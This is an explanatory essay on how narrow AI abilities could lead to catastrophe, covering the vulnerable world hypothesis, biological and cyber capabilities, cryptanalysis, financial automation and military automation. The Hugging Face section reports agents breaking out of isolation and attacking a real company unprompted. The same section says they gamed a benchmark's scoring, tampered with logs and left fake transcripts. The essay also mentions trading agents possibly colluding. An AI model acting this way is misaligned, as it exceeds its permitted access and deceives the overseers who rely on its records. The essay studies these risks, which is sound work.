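*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that policy should depend on specific abilities, such as engineering a virus, and not on whether a system counts as AGI. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the paper, also led the work on the ten-domain score meant to make AGI measurable, but *Superintelligence Strategy* treats the term as too vague to be useful. Models in 2024 could solve complex physics problems but could not reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry". If abilities develop this unevenly, there may be no clear moment when AGI arrives. A government that waited to act until AI could fold clothes and drive a car might find that AI had already learned to engineer a virus.

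Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang still consider superintelligence a useful term, and expect automated AI research to produce it. In their example, a developer makes 10,000 copies of an AI that does AI research 100 times as fast as a person. Even if the copies sped up overall progress only tenfold, they would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

The three abilities are therefore dangerous for different reasons. A terrorist could use an AI's skill at virology or hacking even if no superintelligence ever existed, whereas automated research is dangerous largely because it might produce one. Someone who thinks that only superintelligence threatens human survival could still support all three tests, using those for virology and hacking to prevent lesser catastrophes and the one for automated research as an early warning.

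Such a list covers only the dangers its writers thought to include. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a gradual loss of control in which companies and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because their competitors are doing so. This could happen without any of the three abilities. But waiting for AGI could miss the same danger, and a government can add to a list as it learns more. A short list of abilities is a useful minimum for safety testing, but passing the tests would not prove that a system was safe.

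### One discovery might be enough

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers how a single invention could devastate civilisation. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and it later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could have made a bomb from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Other physicists would have worked out the method, so governments could not have kept it secret for long. They could hardly have confiscated all the world's glass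 and metal either, so sooner or later people would have started destroying cities.

The hypothesis is that technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, the police cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out attacks, and states cannot reliably solve global problems together. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or world output falling by more than half for over ten years. Such devastation need not be an existential catastrophe, and Bostrom treats the claim that technology will lead to one as a separate hypothesis.

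The number of people who have the means to attack makes a great difference. If *N* people have the means, and each independently has a probability *p* of using them, the probability of at least one attack is:

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose each person with the means to carry out an attack has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, independently of the others. The probability of at least one attack is about 1% if 10,000 people have the means, and more than 99.99% if ten million do.

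The damage each attack does also matters. Bostrom imagines a world in which five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive. But if those five people could instead make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably collapse within a few years.

An AI could help bring about such a world with very few abilities, and in the extreme case with only one dangerous ability and no goals of its own. A specialised system might discover the easy method, or a general model might teach it to people who could not have followed it alone, which would raise *N*. The attackers would supply the motive, the planning and the delivery.

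A technology could also be devastating if only governments had it. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which missile submarines were easy to track, other nuclear weapons were easier to destroy and launches were hard to detect. Each side might then have believed it could win by striking first, and feared that the other believed the same. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that AI might make the oceans "transparent" in this way. A system that found submarines might be as specialised as a chess engine, and their three tests would not detect the danger. But finding the submarines would not be enough to win by striking first if the other country could still launch its other missiles in time.

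Bostrom regards the hypothesis that the urn contains a black ball as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) sets out a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis" that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and global government stay as weak as they are. Nielsen implicitly believed this for most of his life but now takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously.

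One argument that there is no easy way to destroy everything is that it would already have happened by chance. Nielsen replies that only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange matter have arisen by chance, while someone who understands the science can search for the dangerous ones directly. If AI speeds up that search, humanity's survival to date becomes weaker evidence of safety. Nielsen also calculates that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity, so energy is not much of a barrier. Whether an easy method of destruction exists also depends on the state of the world. A pathogen that would cause a pandemic in one population might fail in another that was already immune, so better vaccines might remove some of the danger even if the knowledge of how to make the pathogen had spread.

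Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to comparing invention to drawing balls at random. New technologies grow out of existing ones, so researchers could map where the dangerous ones are likely to be. He also argues that totalitarianism radicalises many of the people willing to destroy civilisation, so limiting it would reduce their number.

Reducing the number of willing attackers would help most when few people had the means. Halving *p* in the example with ten million people would still leave the probability of an attack above 99%. With 10,000 people, it would reduce the probability from about 1% to about 0.5%. Mapping dangerous technologies could help keep *N* small, but only if the map stayed secret, because a detailed map would show attackers where to look. Szilard faces the same problem in Bostrom's story, where he cannot persuade other physicists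 to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret.

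## Harm through one highly developed skill

Researchers can partly test the idea behind Bostrom's hypothetical easy bomb, that one strong ability could be enough for a disaster. They have set a drug-discovery program to look for poisons, given beginners a chatbot to help with laboratory work, and let language models attack simulated company networks. The evidence is much stronger in computer security than in biology. A model can carry out a whole computer attack itself, but someone would still have to make a pathogen it designed.

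### From a skill to an attack

A dangerous skill causes harm only when a person or an AI agent uses it, and that user still has to overcome every obstacle the skill doesn't remove. How much difference an AI makes therefore depends on how scarce the skill was before the AI supplied it and on what other obstacles remain.

Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out a certain attack. Ten of them have the expertise, and one in ten of those could also get the materials and avoid the police. On average, one person would succeed. If a model gave all 1,000 the expertise and nothing else changed, about 100 would succeed. But if half of them had been experts already, the model would only double the number, from 50 to 100. And if the other obstacles stopped all but one in 10,000 people, the expected number of successes would be 0.1 even if all 1,000 had the expertise.

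### Designing poisons and viruses

The best-known example of a specialised system with a harmful use comes from *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, which Fabio Urbina and three colleagues published in 2022. Their model normally searched for medicines and penalised molecules it predicted would be toxic. For the experiment, they rewarded predicted toxicity instead. According to the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, the model produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Nobody made or tested the candidates, which included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the model predicted would be even more toxic.

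The review concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such a model, but not that the new molecules were as toxic as predicted. Even if they were, a list of poisons would help an attacker little, because chemists have known of extremely deadly substances for generations and the hard part is producing and spreading a large amount. A chemical also can't multiply, so the damage depends on the quantity. The experiment suggests that a specialised system could contribute to an attack that did large societal harm, but gives little reason to expect a catastrophe.

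Specialised AI models can design viruses, which can multiply. In 2025 Samuel King and colleagues, in *Generative Design of Novel Bacteriophages with Genome Language Models*, used a model trained on genetic sequences to design whole genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* reports that this raised concerns about similar work on small viruses that could cause a pandemic.

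Going from designing a bacteriophage to designing a virus that endangers people is a large step. King's team were experts with a well-equipped laboratory, and they could test hundreds of designs on bacteria in a dish, which nobody could openly do on people. But *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* also notes that biological models can increasingly predict results that used to require animal experiments, so the need for testing may become less of an obstacle. At present, the bacteriophage study is good evidence that AI can design a working virus but weak evidence that it can design a dangerous one.

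Keeping track of such systems is already difficult. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Most are probably no more useful to a terrorist than ordinary lab equipment, but someone has to identify the exceptions.

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for dangerous sequences, which is one obstacle to producing a harmful design in a laboratory. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools*, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues tested whether this software would recognise harmful proteins after AI had redesigned them. They generated more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern and ran them through four screening tools, which missed many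 of them. Developers then released updated versions, which caught about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

This work was done entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have been harmful. The repair is encouraging because only a few developers had to act, and they did so before the paper came out. But the improved software protects people only where companies screen their orders.

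### Beginners in the laboratory

Biological design tools mostly help people who are already experts, while language models could help everyone else. Sandbrink (2023) treats these as separate risks in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*. A language model might explain published methods and help a non-expert with laboratory work, which would let more people misuse biology. Design tools could increase the harm that the worst possible pathogen would cause. In the example of the 1,000 attackers, a language model would increase the number who succeed, and a design tool would increase the damage each one does.

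The best test of the first risk is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind. It randomly assigned 153 beginners to two groups and gave them a series of tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

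The models seemed to help with one task, growing cells. About 69% of the people who had them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, although that gap could be due to chance. People with the models also needed less time and fewer attempts. The paper suggests that beginners often couldn't tell when an answer was wrong or incomplete, and didn't know what to ask next. A model can score very well on technical questions written by experts and still be of limited use to someone who doesn't know the terms.

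Models appear to help more with written work than with laboratory work. In a trial Anthropic described when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Writing a plan is much easier than getting a result in the laboratory, where a beginner may contaminate the sample without noticing.

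The laboratory trial offers limited reassurance, because so few people in either group finished that it could easily have missed a real effect. Even if the models had doubled the success rate, from five people to ten, the difference would probably not have been statistically significant. The trial also used models from mid-2025. A year later, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, with the company's filters for dangerous biology switched off. On three of four knowledge benchmarks, it beat every model SecureBio had previously tested, according to the organisation's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

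Higher scores on those benchmarks don't guarantee better help in the laboratory, as the laboratory trial showed. But Sandbrink expected that models that can process images and other data would become better laboratory assistants. A model with a camera feed might detect the contaminated sample. A trained biologist who lacked one particular skill would also be more dangerous than a complete beginner, because they would know which answers to distrust. A trial of beginners can't show how much AI would help such a person.

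### A general model doing specialised work

Sandbrink warned that language models and biological design tools might converge, which could make worse pathogens possible and available to more people. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* provided evidence of this convergence. It describes how OpenAI's general-purpose models designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code, work that researchers used to leave to specialised systems.

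In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) attached to their targets, with at least one success for each target. RFdiffusion, a specialised model, had a success rate of 19% in its original paper. The two figures come from different experiments, so they do not establish which system is better. GPT-6.2 also relied on specialised models to turn its shapes into sequences and choose which candidates to test.

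The second experiment, in which the models rewrote parts of existing antibodies, went better. For one group, 128 of 182 new sequences still attached to their targets, as did 179 of 272 for another. This task was easier because the original antibodies already worked. On a computer-only test of designing proteins around a given feature, an unreleased OpenAI model met the requirements 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2's three-dimensional designs scored slightly below RFdiffusion's.

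A protein that attaches to its target may not be a medicine, let alone a weapon. The experiments matter because the same model can also write software, read papers and answer a beginner's questions. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol could reproduce published biological AI tools and run protein-design workflows. A rule that covered only specialised biological models would not cover a general model that could rebuild them.

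The evidence that AI could help someone make a biological weapon is piecemeal. Specialised systems can design working viruses that infect bacteria, and general models can explain and plan a great deal and now do some of the design. No study has shown an AI taking someone from a bad intention to a working weapon, and no study could do so ethically. This is still a credible route from narrower systems to catastrophe, because a pathogen can spread and a single success could be enough. But the experiments don't show that anyone could complete that route, or how likely that is, and they don't directly support the claim that such systems could cause extinction.

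### Breaking into a company network

A computer attack requires no physical action, so an AI agent with the right skill can carry out all of it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests this skill using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range representing a small, weakly defended company. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

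AISI then built a much harder range called Zero Energy. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no weak point planted for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models still got through it in every run that finished.

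| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would also do that about one time in twenty. Even a 78% success rate would be remarkable on a network that AISI's chief executive expected to remain unbeaten for much longer.

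The test conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, that OpenAI's safeguards were off and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of a security team may be the biggest difference from a real attack. AISI noted that its earlier ranges also lacked active defenders and had no penalty for setting off alerts. The median run took 15 hours, which would give real defenders time to notice an intruder and disconnect it. The test therefore shows that the models can break in, but not whether they can avoid detection.

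The safeguards may be a temporary obstacle, because anyone can download an open-weight model and try to remove its safeguards. In AISI's 2025 evaluations, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models in cyber ability, and the gaps later narrowed. If the lag stayed under ten months, an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra would appear by about September 2027. This date is only a rough guide, because AISI warns that the past gap may not predict how quickly open-weight models will match the recent jumps in ability.

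Results from tests on real products are less one-sided. The security company Irregular had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra look for unknown flaws in software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the "hard" challenges than on the "medium" ones, so the labels may not reflect how difficult the challenges are for a model. It still failed most of the hard challenges and all of the elite ones. These failures are consistent with the AISI result, because an attacker can take over a network through its weakest point without breaking the best-protected product on it.

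OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, and AISI considers its own results consistent with that rating. OpenAI applies the label to a model that can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack against well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Irregular's figures leave some doubt about whether GPT-6 Astra meets the first condition, and AISI's range is closer to the second.

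These are general systems with uneven abilities, not specialised hacking programs. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that attack skills are increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomous work. This partly supports the objection that dangerous abilities come with many others. But a model can be very good at programming and still be far from superintelligence. Whether developers can remove the hacking skill and keep the rest is a separate question.

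An attacker who controls one company's network can ruin the company, but the country would recover. The damage would be far worse if the target ran hospitals, payments or electricity, or if attackers hit thousands of companies at once. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years. Given the range results, large societal harm is a realistic possibility with existing models. A catastrophe would require something worse, such as a blackout lasting weeks, and no test has come close to showing that AI could cause one.

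### An attack on a signature scheme

Breaking a widely used cipher could do more damage than breaking into one network, because the same mathematics protects millions of systems. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check who sent a message or an update. A team that included researchers at Leiden University designed HAWK to withstand future quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes HAWK as experimental.

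The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving the number of bits cuts the work by far more than half. If a scheme's strength fell from 128 bits to 64, an attack would take 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸, or about 18 billion billion times fewer.

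Claude took about 60 hours to develop and verify the attack, which cost roughly $100,000. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that people mainly managed the project and checked computations, rather than contributing expertise in cryptography. That expertise therefore came largely from the model. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the flaw.

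Such failures were already common among candidates for new standards, which is why candidates go through years of review. Researchers once broke another candidate in about an hour on a laptop. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says the work affects no system in use. It also describes a better attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but the full version remains secure.

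The flaw found in HAWK is the closest example so far of a dangerous discovery by an uneven general system, and in practice the discovery helped defenders. The designers withdrew the signature scheme the next day, PostQuantum.com reported in September 2026, before anybody depended on it. A similar flaw in a scheme that banks and software companies already used would be far more serious, since they might need years to replace it. If a criminal found the flaw and kept it secret, the banks and companies wouldn't know they needed to replace the scheme.

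### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of challenges in turning known software flaws into working attacks. Many of the agents broke into the real network of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, though nobody had asked them to. In AISI's tests, by contrast, people had told a model to attack a simulated network.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the incident, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how ExploitGym scored their answers.

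*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on every challenge within four hours. They then spent days working together on ways to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake. Anyone relying on those records alone would have misunderstood what the agents did.

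Unlike in the simulations, the target in this incident was a working company, and no human attacker supplied the motive. The agents broke into another organisation in pursuit of a minor goal. A developer therefore can't assume that a model with a dangerous skill is safe as long as its users are honest.

Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, as well as OpenAI, reached real systems during security tests that summer. Most got in by basic means, such as using exposed login details. These break-ins show poor containment at least as much as advanced hacking skill.

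The Hugging Face break-in fell far short of large societal harm. It also involved hundreds of agents, so it doesn't show what one could have done alone. The agents were general systems with uneven abilities, and their skill at hacking exceeded their makers' ability to contain them. Agents with the same skill and a more destructive goal could have done much more damage.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

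Defenders can use the same skill as attackers to find flaws, and then fix them. OpenAI makes this point about GPT-6 Astra, while accepting that the model needs stronger safeguards. Which side gains more depends on who uses the skill first and how quickly the other side can respond.

So far, defenders have visibly used this skill. Major technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that most servers run on, fixed more than a thousand in one month. These figures come from Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). As of November 2026, experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks.

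Horne still expects a rise, because AI can now find and exploit weaknesses that organisations have put up with for years. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) adds that AI is very likely to make attackers faster and more efficient, though it will probably not change what they want. The lack of a rise so far is reassuring about the models of early and mid-2026, but it is weaker evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released only in November.

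Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, thinks AI favours attackers because they can use it more freely. A criminal loses nothing if an agent crashes a stranger's server, but a hospital has to test each change to its systems before letting an agent make it, because a mistake could wipe out patient records.

Attackers also need only one way in. Suppose a network has 100 known flaws and its owner has a 99% chance of fixing each one in time. The chance that at least one remains unfixed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Finding flaws faster does not help an owner who can't install the fixes.

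Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as its specification requires, could change this by removing whole classes of flaw at once. In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to write machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) contrasts this work with seL4, a small operating system kernel that took 20 person-years to verify.

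The proofs cover 239 points at which data can enter the libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they establish that the program will finish without a crash or memory error for any input under 64 megabytes. Ordinary testing could not do this, because there are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible 100-byte inputs alone, and tests can try only a tiny fraction of them.

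The value of a proof depends on how accurately it describes the program and its surroundings. The 239 proofs assume a particular type of chip and a simplified model of Linux. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose company does verification work, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that writing the proof is no longer the main difficulty. Someone still has to decide what to prove. A program correctly proved never to crash might still send a customer's password to the wrong person. None of the 239 proofs would have stopped the agents that used exposed login details.

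Verification therefore seems to help defenders, but only partly. It is most useful for widely shared code, where one proof can protect every company that uses the library. It helps least with old equipment, careless staff and badly configured networks, which are the weaknesses that cheap agents running around the clock are good at finding. Chismon is probably right that attackers will benefit more over the next few years.

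Defenders need longer to respond to a biological attack than to a cyberattack. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine has to be tested in trials and manufactured before people can receive it. AI has already helped with the design stage. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes how researchers used protein models during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines. Physical work slows down attackers too, but they have finished theirs by the time a pathogen is spreading, while defenders still have laboratory work to do. Prevention therefore matters more in biology than in computing, and checking DNA orders is one of the few defences that work before anyone is ill.

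## Harm through decisions handed to machines in one sector

OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face because they were very good at hacking. Software can also do damage without being especially good at anything, if people let it act on its own and can't stop it in time. Two of the best-documented cases come from the US stock market, and both involved programs far simpler than a language model.

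### How delegation causes harm

The process starts when an organisation lets software make decisions instead of only giving advice. The bank in the earlier loan example would save money because its staff would no longer read every application, but that also means they might not notice a bad rule.

Speed makes this worse. The harm a faulty program does before anyone intervenes is roughly:

H = *r* × *t*

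Here *r* is the harm the system does per minute and *t* is the number of minutes until someone stops it. In an eight-hour working day, a clerk who makes one bad decision an hour makes eight, while a program that makes ten a second makes 288,000.

The harm can also be greater if many organisations use similar systems. Suppose 100 trading firms each have a 5% chance of selling heavily on a given day. If they decide independently, an average of five will sell each day, and the chance that 20 or more will do so is about one in ten million. If they all rely on the same model and it reacts identically everywhere, the average is still five, but there is a 5% chance that all 100 will sell on the same day.

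Errors then spread through the links between institutions. Heavy selling lowers the price of shares that other firms own. Those firms' lenders may ask for money back, which forces the firms to sell too, even if their own software works correctly.

None of this requires superhuman reasoning, and a serious accident doesn't need every part of the process.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The two US market regulators investigated, and *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes their findings at length.

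At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. An E-mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company left the selling to a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

High volume often means there are plenty of buyers, but volume also rises when fast traders buy contracts and sell them again seconds later. The program could therefore sell faster even when nobody wanted to keep what it was selling. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the rule was to sell 9,000 in the next, or 18,000 if traders passing contracts among themselves had doubled the volume.

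The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds, were among the first buyers. But they and the other intermediaries were willing to hold very little, never more than 6,000 contracts combined, according to Kirilenko and colleagues. Other traders bought E-minis and sold the underlying shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

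By 2:45:28, offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to rise.

Many individual shares kept falling, partly because of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if a price drops to a given level. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below the securities' 2:40 prices. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

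The trouble came from how the programs interacted on a day when markets were already unsettled, and it did not require any of them to malfunction. The selling program followed its rule, and Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the previous three days. Testing each program separately might not have revealed the problem.

The five-second pause worked well because there was no new reason to think that American companies had lost much of their value, so buyers only needed time to come back. A pause would do much less in a crisis like that of 2008, when banks held bad loans. Later in May 2010 the SEC, the US stock market regulator, told Congress that it was working with the exchanges on similar pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too far.

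### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it made millions of unintended trades in 45 minutes. SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how it happened:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. The feature split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped once it had bought or sold enough shares.
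2. In 2005, Knight moved the part of the code that counted those shares. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still knew when to stop.
3. In July 2012, Knight installed new code on its eight order-routing servers. The code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked.
4. On 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, customers' orders switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because it no longer counted the results.

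A fault in Knight's software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, at about 1,500 a second. The firm was left with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion and lost more than $460 million on them. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

People had several chances to prevent or limit the damage. Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened, but they weren't designed as alerts and staff didn't generally read them. Once trading began, engineers tried to find the fault while the system was still running. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and this switched on Power Peg on those servers too.

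Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but it hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. The people watching their screens took 45 minutes to stop the program. The position grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so an automatic cut-off at the limit could have stopped the program almost immediately.

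US rules already required brokers to have controls against mistaken orders, and Knight paid $12 million to settle charges that it had violated those rules, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the real market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC noted that Knight fixed that fault without considering whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

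Neither accident caused large societal harm. Knight's was very expensive for the firm and distorted prices for others, while the Flash Crash frightened investors but lasted only minutes. The accidents are good evidence that simple software can act faster than people can correct it, but they only weakly support the idea that it could start a banking crisis.

### Similar models in financial markets

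Regulators now worry about many firms using the same few AI models. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned that common models and data could make trading, lending and pricing more correlated, as Investment Executive reported. A year later the board planned closer monitoring of algorithmic trading and areas where firms' behaviour might become correlated, according to A-Team Insight.

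In 2024, AI made few financial decisions entirely by itself at UK firms surveyed by the Bank of England. The Stack reports that 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions and another 55% involved some automated decision-making. *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech to central bankers by the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026). In March, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had also expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly", as firms expanded their use of advanced AI (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*).

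On trading, Breeden is mainly concerned that agents which respond alike to the same trigger could make a fall in prices worse. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, has also warned that trading agents might collude, or make it harder to find a buyer or seller when markets are under stress. Agents could collude without sending each other messages, for example if two agents each learn that cutting prices provokes the other to do the same, and both stop cutting them.

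There is still little evidence of AI herding. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank is running simulations to find out when herding might happen, and Breeden describes joint work with Germany's central bank on which features of an agent's design might cause it. Correlated trading already happens without AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) from November describes hedge funds that follow similar strategies in several countries' government bonds. When some of them cut their borrowing, French bond yields rose, although the effect on other markets was limited. AI could make firms' strategies more alike, or more varied if firms trained their models on different data and gave them different goals.

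The proposed safeguards resemble those from 2010 and 2012. Breeden suggests considering market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models. These should help against a sudden error, but if AI agents were doing most of the buying, a kill switch could also remove many of the buyers. She doubts that a person could realistically approve everything an agent does. Reuters read the speech as a possible shift from the Bank's long-held position that existing rules were enough (Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*).

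The Financial Stability Board has taken a more traditional approach. In June 2026 it proposed 12 "sound practices", including board oversight, risk assessment and human oversight (Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026)), and it has since finalised them. These would have helped at Knight, where the problem was one firm's bad controls. They would do less about a repeat of the Flash Crash, because many well-run firms can still all sell at once. A banking crisis caused or greatly worsened by AI is plausible, but the case for it so far rests only on argument.

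### Warning, targeting and command

Armed forces have strong reasons to automate decisions. An incoming missile may leave a crew less than a minute to respond, and a commander who takes an hour to choose targets may lose to one who takes five minutes. But no institution can pause a war the way a stock exchange can pause trading for five seconds.

Automated air defence has already killed people by mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, reported in 2005 that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust its software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the panel estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many observations, even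 a system that was wrong once in a million times would probably misidentify a friendly aircraft.

The best-known false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five and told his superiors it was a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably misled the satellites. Petrov couldn't have launched anything himself, so believing the warning would not automatically have started a war, but his report gave his superiors one less reason to consider retaliating.

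Both the Patriot crews and Petrov were "in the loop", but Petrov had a reason to doubt the computer and a few minutes to think about it. Human authorisation is a real safeguard only when the person has both. If a system produces hundreds of targets a day and an officer has 20 seconds for each, the officer's approval adds little protection.

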